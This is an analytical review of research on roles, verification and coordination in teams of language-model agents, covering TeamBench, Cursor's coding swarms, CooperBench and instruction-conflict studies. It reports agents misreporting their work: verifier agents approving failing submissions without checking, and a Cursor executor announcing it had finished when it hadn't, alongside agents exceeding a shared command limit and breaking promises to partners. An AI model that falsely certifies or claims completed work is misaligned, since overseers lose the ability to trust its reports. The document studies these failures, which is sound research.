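The people who worked with agents mostly approved what they received, certifying the work as complete in 16 of 17 sessions. These sessions took a median of 3 minutes and 2 actions. When the researchers later ran the grading script, 4 of the 17 submissions satisfied every check. Teams of three people took a median of 26 minutes and 39 actions. All 11 teams certified their work, but none of it satisfied every check. The later grading couldn't fully reproduce one kind of test, so a few of these submissions may have been correct, but most probably weren't, given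 their average partial score of 0.60.

In a survey, team members rated the verifier's contribution 3.75 out of 5, and only 4 of 32 responses blamed missed verification for problems. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier's role is valuable and that current models perform it badly. But people who wrongly approve a program don't know they missed anything, so they are unlikely to report it. The verifier's rating was also close to those for the executor's efficiency and early planning, which were 3.72 and 3.69.

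### Is a badly performed role a role problem?

The verifier's prompt tells it to check every requirement and to approve only if all are satisfied. An agent that replies with a one-line approval has the information it needs about its duty, and no other instruction tells it to skip the check, so this is neither role ambiguity nor role conflict by Kahn and colleagues' definitions. Poor checking by a weak model fits well as an explanation, especially since the false approval rate doubled from one model to another under the same prompt.

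The verifier's lack of a command line creates a role conflict. A verifier that can't run a program will miss faults that are hard to see in the code, and it has to rely on tests that the executor chose and ran. The human verifiers had the same restrictions and approved everything, which suggests that the role itself is part of the problem. But the restrictions don't account for every approval, since the models sometimes skipped reading they could have done.

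The obvious test is to let verifiers run the program but not change it, and count the false approvals that remain. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) ran a related experiment on a task about writing tests from a specification. The software accepted an approval only if a visible check passed when rerun. Sign-offs were missing or false in 5 of 5 ordinary runs and 2 of 5 runs with this rule. The rule's own effect is unclear, because the count also fell to 3 of 5 when agents could see the shared state but the software enforced nothing.

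### What the planner knows and the executor doesn't

Kim and colleagues found that the executor retained only 21% of the critical words and numbers that the planner had picked up from the specification. This probably overstates the loss of information, because an executor can satisfy a requirement without repeating its wording. Still, members of the human teams also named information missing across roles as a problem in 14 of 32 survey responses, second only to time pressure.

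This is a case of lost information rather than role ambiguity, like the dropped remark about dates in the expenses team. But the role specification made the loss possible by giving one role the knowledge and another the power to act on it.

Adding agents doesn't help if none of them has the missing fact. Heng proves that if *k* situations look identical to a team but each requires a different action, the team can't guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. Because its inputs are identical, the team takes each action with the same probability in all *k* situations, and each action is right in at most one of them. The *k* success rates therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one is no higher than 1/*k*.

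An experiment with 40 logs of changes to a shared setting showed the effect clearly. The final event in each log was hidden, leaving three possible answers. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol got 17 right when it worked alone at medium effort and 13 right when it worked as a planner and a verifier. After the researcher added one sentence with the missing fact, it got all 40 right.

In TeamBench, the verifier also reads the specification, so it has access to the fact and can tell the executor what it overlooked. In practice, little information seems to reach the executor this way. On hard tasks, teams with an executor and a verifier but no planner scored about the same as a single agent without the specification.

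Kim and colleagues tested whether teams do well because the planner relays the specification. If so, they reasoned, teams should gain the most over Solo on tasks where the specification most helps a single agent. Instead, the two quantities were negatively correlated (−0.45). This is weak evidence against the relay explanation, because the Solo score appears in both quantities with opposite signs. A lucky Solo run makes the specification look more valuable and the team's gain look smaller, so some negative correlation would appear in any case.

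### Where teams help

On a set of 155 tasks, all with Gemini-3 Flash, the full team's partial score averaged only 0.5 points higher (out of 100) than the Solo agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the Solo agent did worst, but the verifier's interventions lowered the team's score by about 10 points on the fifth where the Solo agent scored at least 90.

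Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. The tasks with the lowest Solo scores include many where the agent was unlucky, so a second attempt would tend to go better, whether by a team or by the same agent. Second attempts at the tasks with the highest Solo scores would tend to go worse. A fairer test would sort the tasks by their scores in one Solo run and compare the team's scores with those from a second Solo run.

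An analysis of 472 model-task pairs suggests that luck doesn't fully explain the gains. The largest gain, 7.6 points, came at a Solo score of about 0.54, whereas luck alone would have put it at the lowest Solo scores. Teams may help most when a model can do about half of the task and needs the rest spelled out, and less when the task is far beyond it.

Roles seem to help more when they come with different tools. In five tasks, the planner could use an analysis program, such as one that scans code for security flaws. The full teams scored 60.6% on average, compared with 44.9% for teams without this analysis. The gain was largest when the planner had a tool for auditing the outside packages a project depends on.

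Dividing the work can greatly reduce weak models' success rate, for reasons that have little to do with roles. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b passed 17.8% of tasks alone and 2.2% as a team. Models of this size often write tool calls in the wrong format or run out of space before they act, and in a team of three, one agent's failure can make the whole run fail.

### Does the verifier help or hurt?

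Kim and colleagues found that removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points on those 155 tasks. On the TeamBench project page, the versions with and without the verifier tie at 0.592, for what appears to be a set of 147 tasks and the same model. Heng reanalyzed published runs by six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11.0 to 11.6 points.

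The two measures can move in opposite directions even on the same runs. Suppose two tasks have ten checks each. Without a verifier, the executor satisfies nine checks on one task and seven on the other, so the average partial score is 0.80 and neither run passes. A verifier then leads the executor to fix the last fault in the first program, but also to make a change that breaks three more checks in the second. The average falls to 0.70, while the pass rate rises from 0 to 50%. Removing this verifier would therefore raise the partial score and lower the pass rate.

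This can't be the whole explanation, because the partial score in Heng's reanalysis also fell when the verifier was missing, by 0.051. The choice of models probably matters more. Kim and colleagues' result comes only from Gemini-3 Flash, the model that approved the most failing work and also rejected the most passing work. The pass rates on the TeamBench leaderboard, which covers 13 models and 90 tasks, show how much the verifier's effect depends on the model:

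| Model in all roles | Full team | Without a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 34.4% |

Removing the verifier lowers the pass rate by an average of 3.3 points across all 13 models, but raises it by 0.6 points across the 11 models other than Haiku and Sonnet. An average over six models could therefore show a rise or a fall, depending on which six are included. Haiku's fall to 1.1% also looks more like a technical fault than the loss of a good reviewer, since a single Haiku agent with only the brief passed 31.1%.

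The tasks and the amount of work also differ between the analyses. A verifier that rejects a program sends it back to the executor for another attempt, so removing the verifier also removes those attempts. Heng therefore treats the reanalysis as descriptive. It can't separate the effect of the verifier's judgment from the effect of a second try.

### Who signs off when there is only one agent?

The comparison between teams and single agents depends heavily on a sign-off file. By default, the grader fails any run that lacks a valid one. In a team, the verifier's prompt includes an instruction to write this file. The Solo agent's prompt includes an instruction to complete the task to the best of its ability, but no mention of a sign-off.

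In Heng's reanalysis, 102 of 164 Solo runs failed the sign-off check, compared with 26 of 164 team runs. Under the default rule, a run with a faulty sign-off cannot pass, and teams passed 35.4% of the time and single agents 15.9%. Without that rule, the figures are 36.0% and 31.1%, so the rule accounts for about three-quarters of the original gap. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

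The sign-off problem may be the best example of role ambiguity in the benchmark. The grader requires a file that the agent's role prompt never mentions, although some of the task files may mention it. A verifier's prompt names the file. Teams thus gained most of their apparent advantage from one clearly assigned duty rather than from better programs.

The leaderboard scoring already doesn't penalize missing sign-offs, but the Solo results still look odd. Six of the 13 models passed more tasks with only the brief than with the full specification. Sonnet 4.6, for example, passed 27.8% without the specification and 7.8% with it. Extra information shouldn't do that much harm, so something else is probably wrong with these runs, and the Solo figures are a poor baseline for judging teams. Teams also make two to three times as many model calls as the single agent, and Kim and colleagues are still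 working on a comparison that gives both the same amount of computation.

### A limit that no agent owns

Heng also used a TeamBench task to study a responsibility gap directly. The team could run at most 20 commands in total, but no agent was responsible for keeping to that limit. Every role used gpt-6-sol, and each version of the team attempted the task five times.

| Version of the team | Runs over the limit | Average partial score |
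|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 0.860 |
| All agents see the current count | 4 of 5 | 0.860 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 0.874 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | 0.960 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the agents the count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but this was usually not enough to meet the limit. An earlier version of the software guard made no difference because it counted something other than the commands the limit applied to.

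Ambiguity about the limit can't easily explain this result, since most teams exceeded the limit even when shown an exact count. Diffusion of responsibility fits better, because each agent could reasonably think that its own next command was worth running and that another agent should economize. Heng describes the two successful versions as giving the limit an owner, but in one the owner is the software, and in the other each agent has a separate limit that the software enforces. No version gave one agent, by prompt alone, the job of keeping the team under 20 commands, so the experiment can't show whether a named owner would have been enough without enforcement.

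## Cursor's coding agents and other teams left to divide the work themselves

Developers can give several agents the same powers and let them divide the work, rather than deciding in advance which agent will plan, write or check. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried this on very large programming projects and then replaced it with planners and workers. The results of a controlled experiment on smaller coding tasks also favor assigned work. But in another 2026 experiment, agents that picked their own roles scored 12% to 14% higher than agents that got their roles from a coordinator.

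### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin of Cursor described the company's first attempt at letting coding agents divide the work themselves. The agents were equals. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to hold a lock while it changed the file.

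Agents held locks too long or failed to release them. Some crashed while holding a lock, tried to take one they already had, or changed the file without one. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents tried to claim the same free task, the first write succeeded and the second agent had to read the file again.

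This was simpler and sturdier, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took on the job of getting a whole feature to work, and the team stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

### Which of these failures were about roles?

Role ambiguity doesn't explain the lock failures. Lin wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account published soon afterward, that the agents didn't understand what holding a lock meant and that more prompting didn't help. It should have helped if they had only lacked information about their duties. The waiting wasn't a role problem either, because twenty agents that all need the same file will form a queue however clear their duties are.

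The agents' neglect of hard tasks fits role theory better. It was a responsibility gap, since no agent was required to take a hard task, though any could. Diffusion of responsibility also predicts this neglect.

Another explanation for the agents' choice of small tasks requires neither idea. A large change takes longer and touches more files, so it is more likely to collide with another agent's work. Lin reports that the agents were avoiding contention and conflict. An agent that picks small tasks for this reason may understand its situation well.

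Cursor made too big a change to separate these explanations. It could have separated them by naming one agent as the owner of a hard task and changing nothing else.

### Planners, workers and a judge

In the design Lin described in January, planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, finished it and submitted the result without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Lin reports that this design solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, which Cursor never meant for outside use.

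According to the later account, Cursor tried several arrangements. In one, a planner handed its plan to an executor, which assigned tasks to workers and was solely responsible for the outcome. This team could go no faster than its slowest worker, and it couldn't change its plan until the next cycle. Cursor therefore let the executor do the planning too, and removed the judge.

The executor then began to sleep at random, do the workers' tasks itself, create too few tasks and announce that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin counts nine duties it held at once, including planning, editing code, reviewing it, merging it and judging whether the project was done. Some of these duties conflict, since an agent trying to finish the work also decides whether it is finished. Inter-role conflict could therefore explain the failures, but so could simple overload. Lin later suggested a third explanation,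 that an agent that both plans and implements fills its limited input with details and loses track of the goal.

In the final version, each planner owned a defined part of the project and wrote no code. Each worker had its own copy of the code and sent its planner a report with its results, concerns and any departures from the task.

Cursor also removed an integrator, a role it had created to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes. The integrator's duties were clear enough, but it became a bottleneck because all the work of several hundred workers had to pass through it.

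A better example of role conflict arose when Cursor, for a time, required every change to leave the whole program free of errors. When one agent introduced a small mistake, the others couldn't submit their own work without fixing it, even though it was outside their tasks. Many left their assigned work and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor solved this by dropping the requirement and tolerating a small, steady number of errors.

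This is a company's own account of its research, and it includes no controlled comparison. Lin doesn't report how many runs each design had or score the designs on a common task. The last design also removed the shared coordination file and gave agents narrower tasks, so its success can't be credited to the roles alone.

### A redesign with the same two roles

In July 2026, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, did report a comparison. Cursor's old and new systems had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same time limit. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. The runs with the model Grok 4.5 differed most in how often agents got in one another's way:

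| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

In the old system, planners unaware of each other built the same component in different places, and the Grok run ended up with three separate SQL packages. A team with assigned roles can therefore still duplicate work on a large scale. This comparison can't show whether roles help, because both systems had planners and workers.

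Cursor responded by changing the prompts to require planners to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no question was decided in two parts of the project. Role theory would support this change, because the old roles made clear who planned and who coded but not which planner settled a given question. But Cursor also introduced new version-control software, shared design documents and several kinds of review, and it doesn't report the effect of each change.

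This kind of waste doesn't always show up in test scores. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908.

Before the redesign, many agents each added a little code to the same popular files, and no agent was responsible for keeping those files small. Workers can now flag an overgrown file, and the software blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up.

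Cursor also brought back part of the integrator's job. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts between their changes. By July, Lin had found that they did this badly because they tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Unlike the integrator, it acts only when two changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

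### Assigned tasks against claimed tasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares assigning subtasks to agents in advance with letting the agents claim them while exchanging messages, an experiment Cursor didn't run. Teams of one to five agents worked on three coding projects, each with twenty subtasks. All the agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

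| Median result | Assigned subtasks | Claimed subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that claimed their own subtasks were typically slower than a single agent. Two agents would edit the same file at once, or one would overwrite a teammate's finished file or start a subtask before the code it depended on existed. These teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. The differences in speed and failed tests held for each of the three models.

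This is the strongest evidence here that unclear ownership causes clashing work, because the models and projects were the same in both conditions. But it probably shows the best case for assigning work, because the researchers knew exactly which subtasks depended on which, information that an orchestrator dividing an unfamiliar project doesn't have.

Fixed assignment also let a slow agent hold up the rest. Cursor had the same problem with its executor. Agents that claimed their own work waited less because they could pick up what a slow teammate hadn't started.

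Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found that assigning work also helps when a language model does it. In their automated research system, an advisor agent reads the results so far and gives each worker a specific experiment. They resumed runs from the same saved state with and without these assignments, and the runs without them progressed more slowly on average in every comparison. Workers without assignments kept building the same feature. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

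In one reported run of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, although one of them had posted a note claiming it. Because of that note, role ambiguity is a poor explanation for the second overlap unless the other agent never read it or had no rule that made a claim binding.

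### When the orchestrator forgets a part

Orchestrators can also leave part of the work unassigned. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial coding agents that can start helpers during a task. In one run, the main agent had to rebuild a software library. It divided the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client among five helpers, but assigned the core module to none of them. One helper reported that the missing code made full testing impossible, but the finished library still lacked the module and failed every test.

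Annotators read 1,062 runs and found 804 instances of coordination failure. Only 16 (2.0%) were work without an owner, and another 23 were incomplete instructions to a helper. Together, these two categories, which look like role ambiguity, made up 4.9% of the failures. Agents writing to the same or related files at once accounted for another 213 instances (26.5%). Some of those clashes may also come from unclear ownership, but separate workspaces would prevent many of them without any change to the roles. If unclear ownership caused all of them, role ambiguity's share would rise to 31%.

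Overlapping work is also common outside experiments. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 33,596 code changes that agents proposed to public projects. Of these changes, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. When researchers tried to combine 716 pairs of changes that were open at the same time, 167 pairs had conflicting text. The researchers had chosen the sample to include many pairs from different agents, so the overall conflict rate could well be lower.

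### Two agents with one feature each

Clear assignments don't guarantee that agents' work will fit together. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark from Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

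| Model | Successes by one agent, of 652 | Successes by two agents, of 652 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Across the five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents. Lost information explains this gap better than unclear roles. Each agent in a pair had a written description of its feature, a plan for building it and a warning that the two sets of changes would have to merge, so its own duties were fairly clear. But it could not see its partner's feature description or code, while the single agent had everything in one place.

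Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which could have supplied the missing information, but GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messaging. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Some agents agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed because they never discussed what values their two pieces of code should use.

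Khatua and colleagues also looked for the causes of 50 failures. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, and the partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Neither is role ambiguity, because the agents had the information. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions, and only these could count as role ambiguity.

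On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to pass, some of this decline would be expected even if coordination got no harder. Two agents that each succeed independently 83% of the time would both succeed about 69% of the time, and four would all succeed 47% of the time. The further drop from 47% to 30% suggests that coordination gets harder as the team grows.

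### Sixteen agents and one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a team much like Cursor's first one that did far better. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with no orchestrator, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git made the second one choose another. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel.

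Both teams used locks and had agents of equal status, so a difference in roles can't explain why only one team's locks worked. Cursor's agents all waited for one file, whereas each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so an agent that lost a claim could start on another task immediately.

The work was also easier to divide. Carlini's test suites contained hundreds of separate failing tests, and agents usually took the next most obvious problem. This approach stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so fifteen of them were adding nothing.

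Carlini solved this with a new test program rather than by assigning roles. The program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' own compiler, so different agents found different bugs in different files. The agents had duplicated work because the task had only one visible next step. Clearer instructions about ownership could at best have made fifteen of them wait.

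Locks also don't stop agents from repeating a task after it is finished and its lock is released. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 simple agents, which were not language models, choosing from a shared pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task. With locks the figure was 64%, and with locks plus a shared record of finished tasks it was zero. It was zero because the simulated agents were designed to always skip tasks on the record, which real agents may not do.

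Carlini did give a few agents special duties. One agent's job was to find and merge duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. Others handled documentation, speed and code quality. Carlini doesn't compare the results with and without these specialists.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* is the main evidence against assigning roles. Its tasks were synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system or settling a dispute over resources between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief. A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality. The quality score is the sum of these four grades divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

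A pilot with eight agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini, compared four ways of dividing the work:

| Protocol | How agents get roles | What they see first | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each chooses in turn | Finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All choose at once | Other agents' stated intentions | 0.510 |
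| Shared | All choose at once | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential teams scored 44% higher than the fully autonomous ones in the last row, a gap of 1.86 standard deviations. They also beat the coordinator, and did so again in a larger test with sixteen agents and 120 tasks per model. The sequential teams' quality score was 0.875 against the coordinator's 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 against 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 against 0.713 with GLM-5. These gaps are about one and a half points on the 16-point total, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance.

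The result is credible because it appeared with models from three companies and the coordinator, which fitted its roles to each task, was a reasonable baseline. But the grader was a language model, and *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* acknowledges that such graders may prefer longer answers. The two protocols also differ in more than who chooses the roles. Under the coordinator, agents work at the same time from one plan, while sequential agents can read everything their predecessors wrote.

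A separate test with eight agents compared free and fixed roles more directly. Letting agents choose their roles raised quality by 3.5% with Claude, from 0.574 to 0.594, and lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519. Yet GLM-5 gained 12% from the sequential protocol. The setups differ, but this suggests that much of the sequential protocol's advantage came from agents seeing finished work rather than from choosing their own roles.

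### Did these agents lack roles?

Each sequential agent named a role for itself before contributing, or decided not to take part. In ten tasks, sixteen Claude agents used 115 different role names. When an agent's turn came, it could see what the others had done and work out what was missing, which is most of the information a good role description would have given it. By Kahn's definition, these agents faced little ambiguity. The developer also fixed the order in which they chose, so no two agents could claim the same gap at once.

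Only the fully autonomous agents lacked clear roles. They chose roles simultaneously, knowing only who had done what on earlier tasks, and Dochkina attributes their low scores to duplicated roles. Announcing intentions first barely helped, as with the plans in CooperBench and the posted claim in CORAL.

Two agents can do the same analysis under different titles, so a variety of role names doesn't prove that the work was well divided. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) measured behavior instead. Groups of agents without assigned roles discussed a fictional project, and two other models labeled each message for behaviors such as leading or agreeing. The agents' behavior profiles had an average similarity of 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model, where 1 means identical. Teams built from a single model may therefore find it harder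 to settle into different jobs, although some of the variety in mixed groups could reflect how each model normally writes.

El Kandoussi didn't measure whether the variety improved the work. Part of the study concerns responsibility gaps, because the mixed groups included an agent that always failed. In 15 of 21 runs, no other agent clearly responded to its absence. In the other 6 runs, agents responded 13 times, 8 times only to note that the agent was missing and 5 times to take over or reassign its work.

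CooperBench's agents were free to redivide their two features and occasionally did so successfully. In the successful cases, both agents explicitly confirmed the split. When only one agent announced a split, its partner could easily miss the announcement.

### When agents can divide the work themselves

Whether agents could see finished work may explain much of the conflict in this evidence. Dochkina's best teams could see it, but the paired agents in CooperBench couldn't. In Cursor's final design, planners learned about it from each worker's report before creating more tasks. The coordinator that lost to the sequential teams made a single plan and got no such reports. An orchestrator that follows results as they come in may do much better than one that assigns all the work at the start.

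When agents work on the same files at the same time, seeing their teammates' finished work doesn't stop them from overwriting each other's work, because they can't see what is still in progress. This happened to Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organizing teams. Taking turns avoids the problem but is slower than working in parallel, so it suits sixteen contributions to a business plan better than hundreds of workers building a browser.

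The harm from overlapping work also depends on the kind of task. Two overlapping sections in a business plan waste a little effort and may not bother a grader, but two incompatible versions of a function can stop a program from running. Dochkina found no loss of quality with 256 agents, but the tasks were simple and in a single field, and about 45% of the agents did nothing.

Larger projects give agents more work to divide. In Li and colleagues' study, helpers lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on the benchmark with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on the one with the largest. A main agent assigned the work in that study, so the result is limited evidence about teams that organize themselves. Assigning work may even become more useful as projects grow, because more parts could go unclaimed when agents choose their own.

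The effect of model ability is harder to judge. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their roles, but tested this directly on only two models. In CooperBench, models that were better at programming weren't reliably better at working with a partner. MiniMax-M2 lost a larger share of its successes when cooperating than the weaker Qwen models did. Stronger models may also need a team less. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found that the gain from helpers on hard tasks shrank with newer models.

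An experiment could separate these conditions by varying who chooses the roles and whether agents see finished work, while keeping the models and tasks the same. If role theory is right, a coordinator that assigns roles one at a time, after reading each result, should do about as well as agents that choose their own roles in the same order. If the agents that choose their own roles still do better, role clarity doesn't fully explain the difference, and agents may be better than a coordinator at identifying what they can contribute.

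## Agents given conflicting instructions

An agent can know exactly what its role requires and still be unable to do it all. If the developer tells it to explain the principles behind every answer and the user then forbids explanations, no reply can satisfy both. The harm from such contradictions varies widely between models and depends on whether one sender outranks the other. The best model followed the higher-ranking sender in about 98% of tests on one benchmark. When the senders had equal rank, models usually favored one or compromised, often without mentioning the conflict.

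### A developer's rule against a user's demand

Chat software keeps the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, separate from the user's messages. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, studied what happens inside a model when the two contradict each other. They instructed a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same system rule, but the user's request fits the rule in one and contradicts it in the other. The pairs cover seven types of conflict:

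| Type | System prompt | User |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | Reason deeply | Give a superficial answer |
| Ambiguous instructions | Ask when a request is vague | Don't ask, make an assumption |
| False premises | Correct the user's factual errors | Accept a false premise |
| Cross-domain challenge | Stay in the assigned role | Act as someone else |
| Meta-instructions | Apply the user's feedback | Do the opposite of that feedback |
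| Contextual consistency | Use the earlier conversation | Ignore it |
| First-principles thinking | Find the root cause | Fix only the symptom |

The study is also meant to cover conflicts between fellow agents, but every pair sets a user against the system prompt.

The Contextualized Role Adherence Score (CRAS) measures how well an agent keeps to its role. One language model writes a rubric for each question, and another grades the reply from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: whether the reply serves the goal, fits the role, stays within the role's knowledge and obeys explicit constraints. CRAS is the average of the four grades, so a reply graded 4, 3, 5 and 2 gets 3.5.

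CRAS measures only indirectly which instruction an agent followed. Only one of its four grades is about constraints, and the grade for serving the goal also rewards complete and insightful answers. Wan and colleagues write that the rubrics prioritize the system prompt, but their published prompt for writing rubrics doesn't include that priority. An agent could therefore score higher by writing better answers, even if it handled conflicts the same way.

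### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Wan and colleagues compared every head's attention on the two prompts in a pair. They measured the total change in attention, the change in its overall direction, and the change in how it was spread over the tokens. The heads that changed most were concentrated in layers 19–23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18–22 of Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers call these middle layers, but they are in the second half of both models, since Qwen has 28 layers and Llama has 32.

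They conclude that these layers resolve the conflict, but the two prompts in a pair also differ in wording. In their example, only the conflicting version of the user's message contains a capitalized "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", so some of these heads may be responding to emphatic commands rather than to the conflict. A pair with an equally emphatic but compatible request would test this.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Llama 3.1-8B. The model usually follows the user over the system prompt, but its activations indicate which one it will follow. Steering those activations raised the share of replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. As in ChatDev, the change worked without adding any information, so an unclear role can't be the whole explanation. The test covered one model and four conflicts.

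### Training a few layers

Wan and colleagues then trained the model with LoRA adapters on the selected layers only. The model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse, by minimizing

−log σ(β[R(better) − R(worse)]), where R(y) = Σ c<sub>t</sub> log(p<sub>new</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>) / p<sub>old</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>)).

R is high when the trained model assigns higher probability to an answer's tokens than the original model did. The weight c<sub>t</sub> is the share of attention at token t that comes from the selected heads, so tokens with a larger share count for more. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply it does so.

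They tested the result with two models, four multi-agent frameworks and four sets of exam questions. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 32 combinations, fell in two and stayed the same in one, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. CRAS rose in 31 of them, by 0.7 on average. The largest gain in accuracy, from 29.2% to 34.8% on medical questions, came from a Llama team in the AutoGen framework. That team had started at 21.4% on the four-option MMLU benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may often have failed to produce a usable answer, in which case better formatting could account for some of the gain.

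These exam results are evidence that the trained agents give somewhat better answers in general. The questions don't include conflicts between a user and the system prompt, and Wan and colleagues don't report how often the trained agents obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it. The training data also suggests a general improvement, because the prompts for the "worse" answers specified faults such as inaccurate information and poor structure. One of these prompts lists clinging rigidly to the assigned role as a fault, although the conflict pairs treat staying in the role as correct.

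The choice of layers also mattered less than the name Surgical Alignment of Instruction Layers suggests. On the GPQA science questions, the score of the AutoGen team using Llama rose from 7.8% to 12.1% after training the selected layers and to 11.7% after training random ones. On the medical questions, training random layers produced only about two-fifths of the gain from training the selected ones.

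### One assistant, several bosses

Conflicts can also arise between users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 models three kinds of office work in which one agent serves several people. (This study is separate from the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier.)

In the first test, two to ten users send requests at once. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The prompt lists each user's authority and tells the agent to follow the higher authority in a conflict and otherwise satisfy everyone. One score penalizes the agent for accepting requests it should refuse and for refusing requests it should accept. Another measures whether the agent carries out the instructions it should follow.

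In the second test, the agent guards a secret that only listed users may see, while other users pressure it or pretend to have permission. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits every required participant, and in half the cases people reveal some constraints only when asked.

| Model | Right requests accepted | Instructions carried out | Secrets kept | Authorized users served | Meetings arranged |
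|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

All scores are out of 100. GPT-5.2 kept every secret, but it also failed to serve authorized users about 39% of the time.

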